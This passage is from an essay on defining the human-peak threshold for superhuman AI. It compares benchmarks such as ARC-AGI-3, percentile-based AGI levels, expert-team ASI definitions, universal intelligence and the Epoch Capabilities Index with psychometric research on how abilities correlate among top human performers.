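Measuring learning speed doesn't avoid the problem, because the time an AI takes to learn a task such as chess depends on how well it has to perform at the end. That level could be the human peak or a fixed score that somebody chooses. Chess doesn't need human players for comparison, because engines get their rankings by playing one another, as Manheim explains in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. Few other tasks have such a contest. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks are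 useful enough to count, and anyone who averages learning speeds across tasks has to decide how much weight to give each one.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation that measures adaptation using unfamiliar games. The games come without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. The score compares the AI's speed of adaptation with that of a fairly ordinary person, because h is a middling result among the members of the public who finished the level. This prevents one exceptional player from setting the standard.

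In March 2026, leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Later that year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% for a model running with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. In one run with that software, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It adapted faster than typical people, but a comparison with the median doesn't show that it passed the human peak.

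The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. A human tester earned about $18 for each game completed. The AI therefore used fewer moves than people but cost far more per game.

ARC Prize does not consider the model an AGI because the games are much simpler and more predictable than the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the wider series of ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. An AI that learns new games quickly may be slow to learn a new trade. If so, adaptation speed also has a different human peak for each kind of task.

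## The case for a different standard: percentiles, teams of experts, or no humans

ARC-AGI-3 uses a middling player as its standard so that one exceptional person cannot set it. Several other proposals also avoid using the single best human as the standard. Some use a percentile of adults, one uses tens of thousands of experts working together, and some don't use humans as a reference point at all.

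### Percentiles of skilled adults

Someone at the 90th percentile of a group does better than 90% of it. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, uses percentiles to sort AI systems into levels.

| Level | Standard | Example at a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
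| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | The chess engine Stockfish; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

From level 2 up, the comparison group includes only people with the relevant skill, so for a test of written English it excludes anyone who can't read English. A general system is assigned the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, and at level 5 it counts as artificial superintelligence. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023 at level 1 overall but thought they had reached level 2 on a few tasks, such as writing short essays.

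The main attraction of the scale is that it has levels below the top. A government could attach rules to level 3 or 4 and act before AI reached the human peak. It could also check whether AI had reached those levels without finding a champion, because researchers can estimate a percentile from a sample.

Researchers can estimate a percentile from a random sample, but they can't estimate "100% of humans" that way. Suppose a million people have some skill and researchers test a random 1,000 of them. The tenth-best score is a good estimate of the 99th percentile. With 95% confidence, its true position is between the 98.3rd and 99.5th percentiles. But the chance that the sample includes the best of the million is only 1 in 1,000, and if that person is missing, researchers can't tell from the other scores how much better he or she is. Even if they tested half a million people, they would have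 a 50% chance of missing the best one.

An AI that beat all 1,000 people in the sample would do very well on any percentile scale. Yet at the same level of confidence, as many as 3,000 of the million might still be better than the AI. Showing that nobody is better requires finding the best people and testing them. Chess tournaments do this well because strong players want to enter them, but few professions have anything similar.

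Later work at Google DeepMind deals with the problem by using percentiles rather than the maximum. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving an AI and a large sample of adults the same tasks, instructions and tools, and measuring what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms on each faculty. An AI at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues mention a stronger test, matching or beating the sample's top score on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They add that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

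Many of the tests this measurement plan needs don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public competition to design evaluations for five of the abilities.

The two DeepMind papers also use different reference classes. Morris and colleagues compare AI with adults who have the skill in question, while Burnell and colleagues use a demographically representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The choice can change an AI's level. Suppose 1,000 people in a town play chess and a program beats 990 of them. That puts it at the 99th percentile, which makes it a Virtuoso. If only the 100 members of the chess club count as skilled, and they include the ten people who can beat the program, it falls to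 the 90th percentile and becomes an Expert. The program's rank among skilled adults therefore depends on who counts as skilled. The human peak doesn't have this weakness, since the best player in the club is also the best player in the town.

The scale also defines generality less precisely than performance. Morris and colleagues leave open what proportion of tasks a general system must pass at a given level, though they expect it to be very high but probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scale for treating systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality instead.

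### A well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The paper bases its test tasks on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of human test results.

The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and divides those points among narrower parts. General knowledge, for instance, is split into common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2% each. An assessor tries the AI on tasks for each part and adds up the points. A total of 100% means AGI.

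| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
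| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, so the scores are for models well behind current systems.

The case for this standard is that it requires breadth. A model could win programming contests and still score zero on storing new memories, which nearly every adult can do. Tests at the limits of human ability would not reveal that weakness.

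Easy tasks can also reveal unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy things in general, because its developers kept only starting questions that at least one model had got wrong. But it shows that whether an AI "matches" an adult depends on how many times in a row it has to be right.

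The total can also mislead. An AI with full marks on nine abilities and zero for long-term memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but it might be unable to learn a new job. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, and other weights would give other totals. Morris and colleagues had also warned that many tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine, so researchers should check whether a test is suitable before using it to measure AI.

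The test has a simpler weakness as a threshold for superhuman AI, though, because it stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics in 2025. AI has since helped produce computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but a model capable of that would get the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this limit, and say they aren't measuring AI against the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people.

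### Tens of thousands of experts

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues including Legg and Hutter of Google DeepMind, sets the standard far above any individual. It uses "AGI" for a system of roughly median human ability at most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

One reason to require an AI to beat a large group of people is that it may run as millions of copies, which may or may not count as one machine. That question matters less when the standard is a large group. Genewein and colleagues also want a clear step up from AGI, because they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already.

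Bostrom left organisations out of his definition partly because groups do some things worse than one person does. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the group choose how to work. They define its performance as the best it could achieve, whether by giving the task to its most capable member or by using a team of the ideal size. A group that can recruit anyone in the world can therefore never do worse than the best individual.

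The standard also rises over time, because groups with better technology can do more. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by limiting the group to the technology and knowledge of 2010. The AI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem under that limit. It must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, which would give it a year at most.

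These conditions specify the date and the time allowed, but they don't fully specify the group. "Tens of thousands" of experts could mean 20,000 or 90,000, who would put in 200,000 or 900,000 years of work over ten years. It is also unclear whether "expert-level" people include the very best, which matters in mathematics, where one exceptional person might contribute more than thousands of competent ones. Genewein and colleagues don't specify a budget either, and physicists looking for a new particle would do much better with money for an accelerator.

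Nobody could run this comparison, because it would mean hiring a workforce the size of a large corporation for a decade and barring it from using anything invented since 2010. A rough substitute is to look at problems that whole fields have worked on for longer than a decade. One such problem is whether solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. Genewein and colleagues list an AI proof that they can. Mathematicians had worked on these equations for decades without settling the question, so the proof is some evidence that AI can outdo a field at one problem. But those mathematicians never worked as a single coordinated team, and success on one problem doesn't show that AI can do the same on virtually all tasks.

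A safety rule that used this definition would also take effect very late, because an AI could beat the best person in every field and still not meet the definition if a big enough team could do better. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system that reached only expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too. They chose their definition to discuss how AI might develop after AGI, and a high, approximate bar does little harm for that purpose.

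Genewein and colleagues also consider calling a system superintelligent when it performs almost as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. This standard would not require fixing human performance at a particular date, and researchers could test it one task at a time by comparing the AI with and without helpers. They reject it partly because the bar might be much higher, since people who work with AI can do far more than they could alone. They also think it would encourage the mistaken belief that people had become obsolete, even though getting results that people find worthwhile would still require people.

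### Universal intelligence

Some researchers object to comparing AI with people at all. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ greatly and there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources. A percentile can settle which people to compare AI with, but it leaves the other choices open.

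Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence settles all of them with mathematics. An environment, in their sense, is anything a computer program could simulate that responds to an agent's actions and gives it rewards. For each environment i, let Vᵢ be the total reward the agent can expect, and let Kᵢ be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The agent's intelligence is

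w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + …

where the weight wᵢ is 2 to the power −Kᵢ and the sum covers every computable environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Doing well in one environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts as much as doing equally well in 1,024 environments with 20-bit programs.

Hutter described a theoretical agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score on this scale. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but real systems can approximate it. Genewein and colleagues use the scale to argue that intelligence is a continuum that extends well past the human level.

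The measure is much less useful as a threshold. No procedure can find the shortest program for every environment, so nobody can calculate an exact score for a person or a machine. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, so changing the language changes the weights. Genewein and colleagues point out that the measure applies to a learning algorithm over its whole lifetime, so the fair comparison is with the method that trained a chatbot, not the finished chatbot.

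Most computable environments also interest no one. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the measure to tasks of current or future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. It would also make the measure depend on human judgment again, because people would have to decide which tasks are interesting.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes one attempt to make the idea practical, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, which generates interactive environments automatically and is designed to suit agents of very different speeds and abilities. No test has become the accepted standard. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, AGI Society observed that neither had specified a definition or a test.

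### Capability indices

A capability index ranks AI systems by their results on many tests, without needing human scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Different models have been tested on different benchmarks, so a simple average would be unfair to those tested on harder ones.

The solution comes from item response theory, a statistical method that Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces to educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D on the same scale. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicts a model's score from the gap between them:

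score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is the benchmark's slope, which controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model should score 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below.

A small example shows how the method links tests. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Model A is then one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, so it is one unit above that benchmark and two units above model A. That puts it three units above the easy benchmark, where it should score about 95%. Real scores don't fit perfectly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties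 and slopes that fit best overall.

An index like this can still measure progress after models reach full marks on one test, because its makers can add harder tests. It also doesn't require recruiting experts. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, which help readers judge whether a lead of a point or two is real.

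Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have no natural zero or unit. If Epoch added 100 to every capability and every difficulty, all the predicted scores would stay the same. The scale therefore has to be fixed by choosing two points, which the forum post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166. This means that GPT-6 Astra is ahead of GPT-5 by four-fifths of the distance between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not that it is better than any person at anything.

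Even the distances depend on the method. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, another forum post, compares these distances with IQ points, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. It makes a similar objection to perplexity, another way to rank language models without human scores. A model's ECI score can also change. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166.

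The most serious loss is the score's connection to anything people care about. A comment in the forum discussion *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that the index had no human baseline and no score that corresponded to AGI. A high rank doesn't guarantee ordinary professional competence. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for an employee. A regulator could set a limit at 170 points, but would need other evidence to know what a model with that score can do. Functional thresholds avoid this problem because they are defined by the dangerous ability itself.

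One remedy is to score people on the same scale as models. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tries this and finds that human results are sparse, because researchers rarely give people tests across the full range of difficulty. The four-axis post raises the deeper objection that if each test-taker has one capability score and each benchmark one difficulty score, everyone should find the same benchmarks hard, yet some that are trivial for people are hard for AI. If people do well on test X and badly on test Y while models do the reverse, X must be both easier and harder than Y. The post therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one, which fits such cases better but no longer ranks people and models in a single order.

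*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate scales for different capabilities, with levels based on how much of the world's population could succeed at a task. The levels are logarithmic. If each step were a factor of ten, one person in ten could do a task at level 1, one in a hundred could do a task at level 2, and a task that only one living person could do would be just below level 10. To calibrate the levels near the top, researchers would have to seek out the few people who can do such tasks, because a random sample would almost certainly miss them.

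## Whether people who excel in one field excel in others

If one person were the best in the world at mathematics, diagnosis, poetry and every other field, an AI that outperformed that person in all of them would outperform everyone, so the outstanding-individual and field-by-field readings would set the same standard. But if different people are best in different fields, applying the field-by-field standard requires finding the best person in each.

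For about a century, psychologists have studied how abilities are correlated. People who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others, but the best at one are rarely the best at another. Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true.

### The common factor in mental tests

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. Correlations between mental tests are nearly always positive, so someone with a large vocabulary is probably better than average at arithmetic too. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports results from 217 adults in Ecuador who took 11 tests. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive.

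People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, or g, a single underlying score that accounts for as much of the variation across the tests as possible. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) looked for g outside the rich countries that supply most of the evidence, using 97 samples covering 52,340 people. A single factor emerged in 71 samples. The other 26 produced several factors, but in 23 of them a single factor emerged when those factors were analysed in turn. The main factor explained 45.9% of the variation on average, about as much as in Western samples.

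More than half of the variation therefore comes from narrower abilities and chance. Among AI models, a single factor explained 75% to 79% of the variation in benchmark scores, so people may perform less uniformly across tests than models do, although the tests were very different. The British Psychological Society cautions that the general factor found in every human dataset is not necessarily the same factor each time.

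### Children with exceptional scores

Ordinary samples contain few people near the top. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in 1971, found some of them by giving children the SAT, a college entrance exam designed for 17- and 18-year-olds. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) followed 320 children who had taken the test before they were 13 and scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age in mathematical reasoning, verbal reasoning or both.

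The researchers sorted the children by whether their two scores differed by more than one standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out scores are. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

| Group | Children | Average mathematics score | Average verbal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger in mathematics | 185 | 729 | 473 |
| About equal | 62 | 719 | 632 |
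| Stronger in verbal reasoning | 73 | 556 | 660 |

These figures support both sides. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports that a child needed a score of 500 in mathematics or 430 in verbal reasoning to be in the top 1 in 200. Each group's average score, even in its weaker subject, was therefore higher than the scores of 199 in 200 children. But four-fifths of the children were clearly stronger in one subject than in the other.

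The selection rule explains some of the unevenness. A child needed only one exceptional score to qualify, and children with one such score are much more common than children with two.

### Why the best at one thing are seldom the best at another

Suppose two abilities, A and B, each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. Someone who is x standard deviations above average on A will, on average, be 0.5x above average on B. People in the top 1 in 1,000 on A are at least 3.1 standard deviations above average, and their mean is 3.37. Their mean on B is therefore

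0.5 × 3.37 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations,

which is near the 95th percentile. That is very good, but about one person in twenty does better.

If two abilities were unrelated, on average only one person in a population of a million would be among the top 1,000 on both. With a correlation of 0.5, about 54 people would be, but about 946 of the top 1,000 on one ability would still not be in the top 1,000 on the other.

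The gap is even wider at the very top. The person who scores highest on A out of the million would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on A but only about 2.4 on B, a level that about 7,500 people exceed. Even with a correlation of 0.8, about 50 people would exceed that person's expected score on B. The same person is likely to be the best at both only if the correlation is almost perfect.

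The gifted children fit this pattern closely. The correlation between the two SAT scores was about 0.55 among the children who took the exam in the talent search. The group that was stronger in mathematics and the group that was about equal in both subjects together had 247 children, most of whom qualified on mathematics. They averaged 3.5 standard deviations above the talent-search mean in mathematics, so the formula predicts an average of 0.55 × 3.5, or 1.9, standard deviations above the mean in verbal reasoning, which matches their actual average.

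Those children had already passed a screening test that admitted roughly the top 3% in general ability. Narrowing the range of a sample usually lowers correlations, so the correlation among all children is probably higher than 0.55.

### Whether abilities separate at the top

The example assumes that the correlation is the same at every level of ability. In 1927 the psychologist Charles Spearman suggested that the correlation falls as ability rises, an idea now called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. One possible explanation is that a basic limitation, such as poor short-term memory, holds a weak performer back on every test. Someone without such a limitation can be good at some things and ordinary at others.

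*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a typical result from 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided them into high and low scorers on a verbal test. A single factor explained 43.6% of the variation in scores on seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers.

*Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that correlations between cognitive tests fall, on average, as ability rises. But *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues, 2021) notes that only a little over half of those studies directly confirmed the law. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The common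 factor was stronger in the lower-scoring half at every age, but most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

The effect could also come from the tests. Korneev and colleagues simulated test results with and without a real fall in correlations, and could not clearly tell the two apart with their method. A test with many easy questions and few hard ones, for instance, squeezes the scores of able people together. This is legitimate if the scores are only ordinal, but it changes the correlations. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed by simulation that illness or low motivation on the day of the test can produce the same pattern.

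The case for many peaks doesn't depend on Spearman's law, because the champions of different fields tend to be different people even when the correlation between abilities stays constant. If the law does hold among the very best, the same person is even less likely to be champion of two fields. With a correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.5, about 26,000 people in the million would exceed the A champion's expected score on B, rather than 7,500. But a comparison between the upper and lower halves of a sample of schoolchildren is weak evidence that the law holds among world champions.

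### Strengths and careers

Lubinski and Benbow argue that easy tests created the illusion of "multipotentiality", some educators' belief that very gifted children could succeed equally well at almost anything. If the children tested at age 12 had taken the SAT at 17 instead, nearly all would have scored close to the maximum on both parts, hiding their different strengths. However, a difference between two test scores at age 12 might not matter in adult life.

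*Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences* followed 2,409 people in the top 1% of ability for more than 25 years. Their total scores helped predict how much they achieved, and the difference between their mathematics and verbal scores predicted the field they achieved it in. For example, people stronger in verbal reasoning were more likely to publish a novel, and people stronger in mathematics were more likely to obtain a patent.

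Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, found the same split among the 320 children in the top 1 in 10,000. Of this group, 44% earned doctorates, compared with about 2% of Americans. But achievements in the humanities came mainly from people with relatively high verbal scores, and achievements in science and engineering from people with relatively high mathematics scores.

Spatial ability, such as picturing how objects fit together, also helps predict what kind of work people go on to do. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 children who took spatial tests as well as mathematics and verbal ones. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Mathematics and verbal scores from age 13 explained 10.5% of the variation in which of four kinds of work they had done, and adding spatial scores raised the figure to 18%. That is a lot for a prediction over 35 years,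 but interests, opportunity and other factors account for the remaining 82%.

### Practice and transfer

World-class performance also takes years of learning in one field. According to Sotala, experts rely on mental representations that are specific to a domain and are built through practice with feedback. In a classic experiment by the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon, strong chess players could rebuild a position from a real game after a brief look, but they lost most of their advantage over weaker players when the pieces were placed at random. They had learned the patterns of chess, but their memory for other things was not unusual.

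If skills are specific to a field, training in one field should do little for another. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess and music training and concluded that the benefits don't carry over to unrelated mental skills. Chess players tend to score well on other tests, but this may be because people who are already able are more likely to take up chess and stay with it.

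In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues proposed that differences in how much deliberate practice people had done could largely account for differences in how good they became. Deliberate practice is structured activity that people undertake specifically to improve, as opposed to playing for fun or performing.

Researchers estimate how much practice matters by correlating hours of practice with performance. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in performance that practice explains. Ericsson's original study of violinists implied a correlation of 0.70, so practice explained 49% of the variation. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* compares this with a later meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies and found an average correlation of 0.48 in music, or 23% of the variation.

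Measurement error weakens correlations, so correcting for it raises the estimates. *Facing facts about deliberate practice* (Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues, 2014) found that practice explained about a third of the reliable variation in music and chess performance. In sport, a meta-analysis by Macnamara and colleagues found that hours of practice helped distinguish athletes below the elite level but did not reliably separate national-level athletes from Olympic and world champions.

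Macnamara and colleagues also pooled 88 studies from several fields. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, objected that this analysis counted any activity that could be interpreted as deliberate practice instead of using the original definition. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (Ericsson, 2020) reports that when Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies that met stricter criteria, practice explained more than 50% of the variation in performance after correction. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* compares five meta-analyses by different groups and concludes that practice is important but usually explains less than half of the variation.

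Neither side's figure shows whether excellence is general. The part of performance that practice doesn't explain could come from a general talent, but it could equally come from a talent for one field, an early start or luck. Practice also limits how many fields one person can master. If it takes fifteen years of nearly full-time work to reach the top of a field, a 45-year career is long enough to do so in three. AI is less constrained, because developers can train a model on many fields at once. The shortage of people who are the best in several fields is therefore poor evidence that an AI couldn't be the best in all of them.

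### Early stars and adult champions

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (2025), Güllich, Barth and colleagues reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 adults who had reached the international top level, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, chess players and composers. They concluded that a field's outstanding young performers and its outstanding adults are largely different people. In both chess and international sport, nearly 90% of the individuals differed between the two groups.

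The sports figure comes from two percentages. About 18% of international junior athletes later competed internationally as adults, and about 28% of adult international athletes had done so as juniors. Out of 100 such juniors, 18 would compete internationally as adults. If those 18 are 28% of the adult group, that group has about 64 members. The two groups then contain 100 + 64 − 18 = 146 different people, and the 18 who belong to both are about 12% of them.

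Güllich and colleagues also report that international juniors were 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach the senior international level. Early and later top performers are still "nearly 90% different" because other young athletes far outnumber international juniors. For the same reason, the top-1,000 lists for abilities A and B are about 97% different even though the correlation between the abilities is 0.5.

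The review reports that children in the top 1% on cognitive tests and adults in the top 5% of earners were 99% different people. This figure is especially easy to misread because the second group is five times as large as the first, so the two would be 80% different even if all those children became top earners.

Among the very best adults, the higher performers had reportedly been worse when young. In a comparison of only 24 chess players, those who reached the world's top three were on average 48 rating points stronger at their peak than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points weaker at age 14. In a larger comparison, Güllich and colleagues found that the work of 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less impact in their early years than that of 1,595 nominees who never won.

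Studying only elite performers can distort the correlation between early and adult performance. Güllich and colleagues respond in their review that a narrow range of performance would not explain a negative correlation. This is true in the simplest case, where people are selected only by adult performance, because that selection weakens a positive correlation without reversing it. But if early promise also helps people stay in the elite group, for example by bringing them funding or coaching, some early stars will remain there with weaker adult results, which could make the correlation negative.

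All of this concerns one field over time, so it doesn't show whether a champion in one field could also be one in another. It does affect where to look for the human peak, because testing an AI against the most brilliant teenagers in a field would miss most of the people who will later be its best adults.

### Wide interests and versatility

Güllich and colleagues also looked at how widely top performers had practised. They used two comparisons, one of 45 German Nobel laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest science award, and one of 510 laureates with 2,900 scientists honoured by the Royal Society or the US National Academy of Sciences. The laureates had more experience in other sciences or in activities outside science, such as music, art and crafts. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations, so if experience follows a bell curve, the average laureate had broader experience than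 about 72% of the comparison group. World-class athletes had likewise practised other sports more than national-class athletes had.

Having broad interests is different from excelling in several fields. A physicist who plays the violin well may still be far worse than the best violinists. None of these comparisons measured how good the laureates were at their hobbies.

The reason for the pattern is also uncertain. Güllich and colleagues suggest three explanations. People who try several disciplines may be more likely to find the one that suits them best. This would favour many peaks, because searching helps only if a person's talent differs from field to field. Varied experience may also make people better learners, which would mean that something transfers, even if chess training doesn't improve unrelated skills. Finally, variety may protect people from burnout and injury.

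The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton studied versatility by examining 911 operas by 59 renowned composers. An opera tended to be more successful if its composer had already written more works across all genres, and less successful if the composer had already written more operas of the same type. Breadth seems to have helped, although all of it was within music.

Historiometricians have tried to compare ability across fields as different as music, war and science by estimating the intelligence of eminent people from their biographies. They use childhood evidence, such as the age at which someone learned to read, in place of a test. Catharine Cox's 1926 study is the best-known example.

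The method has serious weaknesses. A child may seem ordinary only because their early life left few records. Biographers look for signs of genius in people who later became famous, and anyone who rates the evidence usually knows what the person went on to achieve. Estimating IQ from a child's early compositions is also circular, because it assumes that musical talent reflects general ability, which is the question being studied.

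Counting the fields in which a person did notable work avoids estimating IQ, but it can overstate how many fields famous people excelled in. Fame in one field draws attention to minor work in another, so a celebrated scientist's poems may survive when better poems by unknown writers are lost.

### Which of the four readings survive

The single-task reading is unaffected, because it requires only the best performer at one task.

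The outstanding-individual reading still holds in a weaker form. The earlier example can be extended to ten abilities, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. In a population of a million, the person with the highest average would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean in a typical field, while that field's champion would be at about 4.9. Roughly 150 people would be better than the all-rounder in that field. An AI could therefore outdo the best all-rounder at all ten abilities and still be behind many specialists. Weighting the abilities differently could also change who counts as the best all-rounder.

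The threshold can still be read as the best human performance in each field. But the evidence shows that testing an AI against a few brilliant generalists can't replace finding the best person in each field, even though the generalists would probably do well in most of them.

Research on individuals can't show how well an organised group would perform. A researcher could study that by giving teams and individuals the same problems and the same total working hours.

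It is also unclear how many separate champions an evaluator needs. To find out, researchers would have to recruit several hundred top performers from fields such as mathematics, medicine, chess and writing, and test them all in every field, using tests too hard for anyone to get full marks. Because practice matters so much, they would also have to give everyone the same training in fields that were new to them. A small panel might stand in for many champions if the same people learned fastest in every field, but evaluators would need a separate champion for each field if the ranking changed from one to the next.

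## How far the best stand above the rest, and in what units

The comparison of champions with all-rounders assumed that abilities follow a bell curve, on which the best person in a million is about five standard deviations above average. Many records of achievement look much more lopsided, with a few people far ahead of everyone else. The size of their lead matters when a definition requires AI to be "much" better than the best humans, because "much" needs a unit, and some forecasters use the gap between the best people and ordinary professionals.

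### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme results lie much further above the rest than they would in a bell curve. An early example is Lotka's law, a rule of thumb that the number of scientific authors who publish n papers is proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there would be 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

The usual model for such data is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of people above a level x is proportional to 1/x^α. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Lotka's law corresponds roughly to α = 1, because the number of authors with at least n papers falls as 1/n.

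*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) compared how well the Pareto curve and the bell curve fit the performance of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples. It measured performance mainly by counting results, such as papers in leading journals, award nominations, election wins and goals. The Pareto curve fitted better in 186 of the samples. Three of the groups show how poorly the bell curve fits the top performers.

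| Group | People | Extreme result | Expected on a bell curve | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural researchers | 25,006 | 10 or more papers in five top journals, 2000 to 2009 | About 35 | 460 |
| Grammy nominees | 3,313 | More than 10 nominations | 5 | 64 |
| Members of the US House of Representatives | 8,976 | More than 13 terms | 13 | 173 |

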